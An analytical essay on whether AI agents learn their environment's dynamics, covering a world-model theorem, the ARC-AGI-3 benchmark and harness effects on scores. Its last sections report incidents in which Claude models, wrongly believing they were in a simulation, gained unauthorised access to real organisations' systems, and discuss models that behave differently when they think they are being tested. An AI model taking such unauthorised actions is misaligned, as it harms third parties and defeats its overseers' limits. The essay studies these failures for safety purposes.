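A bad reply can't trap the agent during this training, because the next prompt starts afresh. A result that assumes a known T therefore applies here without modification. But this T covers very little. If someone asks how to bleed a radiator, T determines what text appears on the screen, while the effect of the advice on the radiator is represented only through the reward function. A rater who knows nothing about heating may prefer the wrong instructions, much as a layperson may approve a bad plan for a power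 station in the off-switch game. If the conversation continues, the next state includes whatever the person writes back, which the agent can't work out in advance.

T is also unknown to a model that runs programs, opens websites or sends messages, unless the model has already learned it. Each command returns text from a system that the model doesn't control and can observe only in part, and some commands, such as a payment, may be impossible to undo.

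### The argument that capable agents must have learned T

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, that there are at least two actions, and that the transition probabilities are fixed. The agent must see the state and choose its actions deterministically. Its goals can be sequences, such as "reach A, then B", or alternatives, such as "do either this or that", and a goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence of steps. The proof also assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

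An observer can then work out each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

We can test what an agent knows about its environment by having it bet on outcomes. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens. We tell the agent to try the door 20 times. It succeeds if it presses a green button first and the door then opens at most k times, or if it presses a red button first and the door opens more than k times. A good agent presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses red when k is 13 and green when k is 14, the door opens about 14 times in 20, or with probability 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.1 can choose wrongly only when the less likely result is at least nine tenths as likely as the other, which limits the error in this estimate.

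This method can infer T only if the observer already knows what the agent is trying to do, whereas inverse reinforcement learning needs T to infer the goal.

For δ = 0.1, the theorem allows these errors:

| Depth of goals (n) | Error if the true probability is 0.5 | Error if the true probability is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

At a depth of 50, an agent can meet the conditions and still treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their agents needn't learn rare transitions, but these are often the ones that matter for safety. The error for common events is large too. When γ is 0.9 and no policy is worth more than 10, the simulation lemma allows an error in value of almost 10 if an action has two equally likely results and the agent's estimate of each probability is off by 0.11.

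Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, some longer than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals, which suggests the result doesn't depend on the agent being good at everything.

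An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the transition probabilities. If two actions have the same effects, either is optimal for any immediate goal, whatever those effects are, so we can't infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem gives some support to the view that a capable agent already knows its environment, but it assumes there are no traps, which are situations the agent can't get out of. The method requires the agent to try the same option repeatedly. A robot can't do this with a door that locks behind it, and its skill at other tasks in the building is no evidence that it knows which door will lock.

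The agent must also have shown its competence in the environment in question. Writing excellent software doesn't show that a model can reach every goal in a hospital's booking system, and finding out would mean letting it act there. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning on the job where it isn't feasible to learn an accurate model in advance. They also point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan.

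A deployed system usually doesn't need to be able to reach every goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model of the environment only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A hospital's booking assistant may need to know exactly which actions cancel an appointment and almost nothing about how the hospital stores its records. The useful test for such a system is whether it can predict the consequences that matter in its job, including the rare ones.

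In a small environment, the extraction method could serve as a test. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to a false picture of the world, the method recovers that picture, and an inspector can compare it with the truth. But the inspector needs a list of all the states, which nobody can make for an environment like the internet. The method also takes up to 100,000 questions for an environment with only 20 states and 5 actions, at 50 goals per transition.

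Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, but with a weaker guarantee. At a depth of 51 and with δ = 0.1, the error in estimating a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.19. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent needs to know the odds only for its first choice and can then do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if delay is penalized.

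An agent's success also doesn't show that it knows its environment if its goals concern only what it observes. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a model whose goal is to see the message "all tests passed" may do equally well on a company's live database and on a copy, so its success doesn't show that it can distinguish them.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

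An agent that doesn't know its environment at the start may still learn it quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a test of this ability. The test consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they keep 110 of the games private.

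The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation calculates the score as follows:

1. It divides the human number of actions by the model's, caps the result at 1.15 and squares it. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1 per cent.
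2. It averages the levels of a game, giving later levels more weight. With five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15.
3. It limits the score for the game to the weighted share of levels that the model completed.
4. It averages the scores of all the games.

Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much a player has to interact with the environment to understand it and reach the goal. The present formula heavily penalises long searches, which an earlier preview of the test did little to discourage. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked entrants by the levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Each entrant could take up to 96,000 steps in a game.

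A single score may still not show how a model failed. A model that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25 per cent. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, although it never worked out the whole game.

In March 2026, the four leading models that the foundation tested scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. A model that completed only the first level of every game, at the slowest pace allowed, would score about 0.27 per cent, so these models had learned almost nothing about most of the games. Scores then rose quickly:

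| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The second and third rows come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the fourth comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The last row, from November, comes from ARC Prize's results page, which also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent only with the adapted setup. For comparison, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

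### What the model remembers

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model in the standard setup chooses which notes to carry from one action to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI measured the effect of such settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

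OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in the adapted setup, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard setup.

Whether a deployed system knows its environment depends partly on the software around the model, which affects what information is kept. The same model may understand a company's network by the afternoon in one product and start from nothing after every command in another, so what looks like an inability to learn may be forgetting. A developer who relies on test results has to check that the product keeps the same information as the test did.

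### Success with a false picture of the rules

A model can complete a game level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two earlier models that each scored below 0.5%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

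More often, the models noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In a game about pouring paint, Opus 4.7 discovered within six steps that one key turned the container and another poured, but it never combined these facts to plan on turning the container before pouring. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

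These cases show why Richens and colleagues require an agent to succeed at many different goals. A wrong T can predict well enough for one task, so an agent that has done the same job a hundred times may have learned only the part of the environment that job requires. Giving the agent a different task in the same environment is a better test than repeating the old one.

GPT-6 Astra behaved very differently from the earlier models. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, invented a shorthand to track the state, and used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. This is direct evidence that a current model can build an accurate picture of an unfamiliar environment from little experience.

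However, the games are easier to learn than most workplaces, because nothing changes between a player's actions and the player sees the whole grid. A mistake in a game wastes actions or loses progress but does no lasting harm, so the scores don't measure how carefully a model would explore where mistakes can do permanent harm. An agent can learn the games faster than people by trying things boldly, but that is the wrong habit when an action can't be undone.

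High scores can also come from preparation for this kind of game. The foundation believes that models had, deliberately or not, learned from large numbers of tasks resembling its two earlier tests. It also describes instructions that researchers wrote by hand after studying a few of the new games. These instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The private games limit this problem, but they are still games of the same general type. A company that wants to know how a model will handle the company's systems has to test it on a safe copy of them.

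### Models that were wrong about where they were

An agent may understand how websites and servers work and still be wrong about which ones it is using. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

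Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

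To test whether the models could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output from its incident, without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79 per cent of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. A second model spent some time investigating whether the internet it had reached was real. It classified 31 per cent of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 66 per cent for a separate copy.

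The models had a good reason to expect a simulation, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias. Suppose the instructions justify 99 per cent confidence in a simulation, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one observation, the probability that the internet is real is only 2 per cent. After ten independent observations, it is 91 per cent. An agent that explains away each observation separately, and returns to 99 per cent confidence in a simulation every time, never reaches that 91 per cent.

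Evidence of this kind cannot help an agent that supposes the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet, because the agent would expect to observe the same things in the copy as on the real internet. The second model concluded that it was in such a copy, and reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of the replays of its investigation. Its belief worked like a dogmatic prior, except that it encouraged the model to act, whereas a fear of traps would have held it back.

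Better evidence didn't always change what the models did. When Anthropic edited one point in Mythos 5's history to make the signs of a real system clearer, the model mentioned that the system might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was real and not a replica reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route. A planner with a correct transition function T and the right reward function would have responded to the weaker evidence too, so ignorance of the environment doesn't fully explain this failure.

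A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was wrong about what people had permitted, which falls under their preferences rather than T. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the action.

These incidents show that a capable model can be badly wrong about its surroundings, but they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

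Testing newer models for the same weakness is difficult. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But a model that always assumes it is in a simulation would also be right in every simulated test, and it would be wrong on a real system. Testers can avoid this problem by showing the model recorded output from real systems, which it can judge without being able to affect anything. They can show it the same output once by itself and once after a long history of work on a task, and measure how much its judgement changes.
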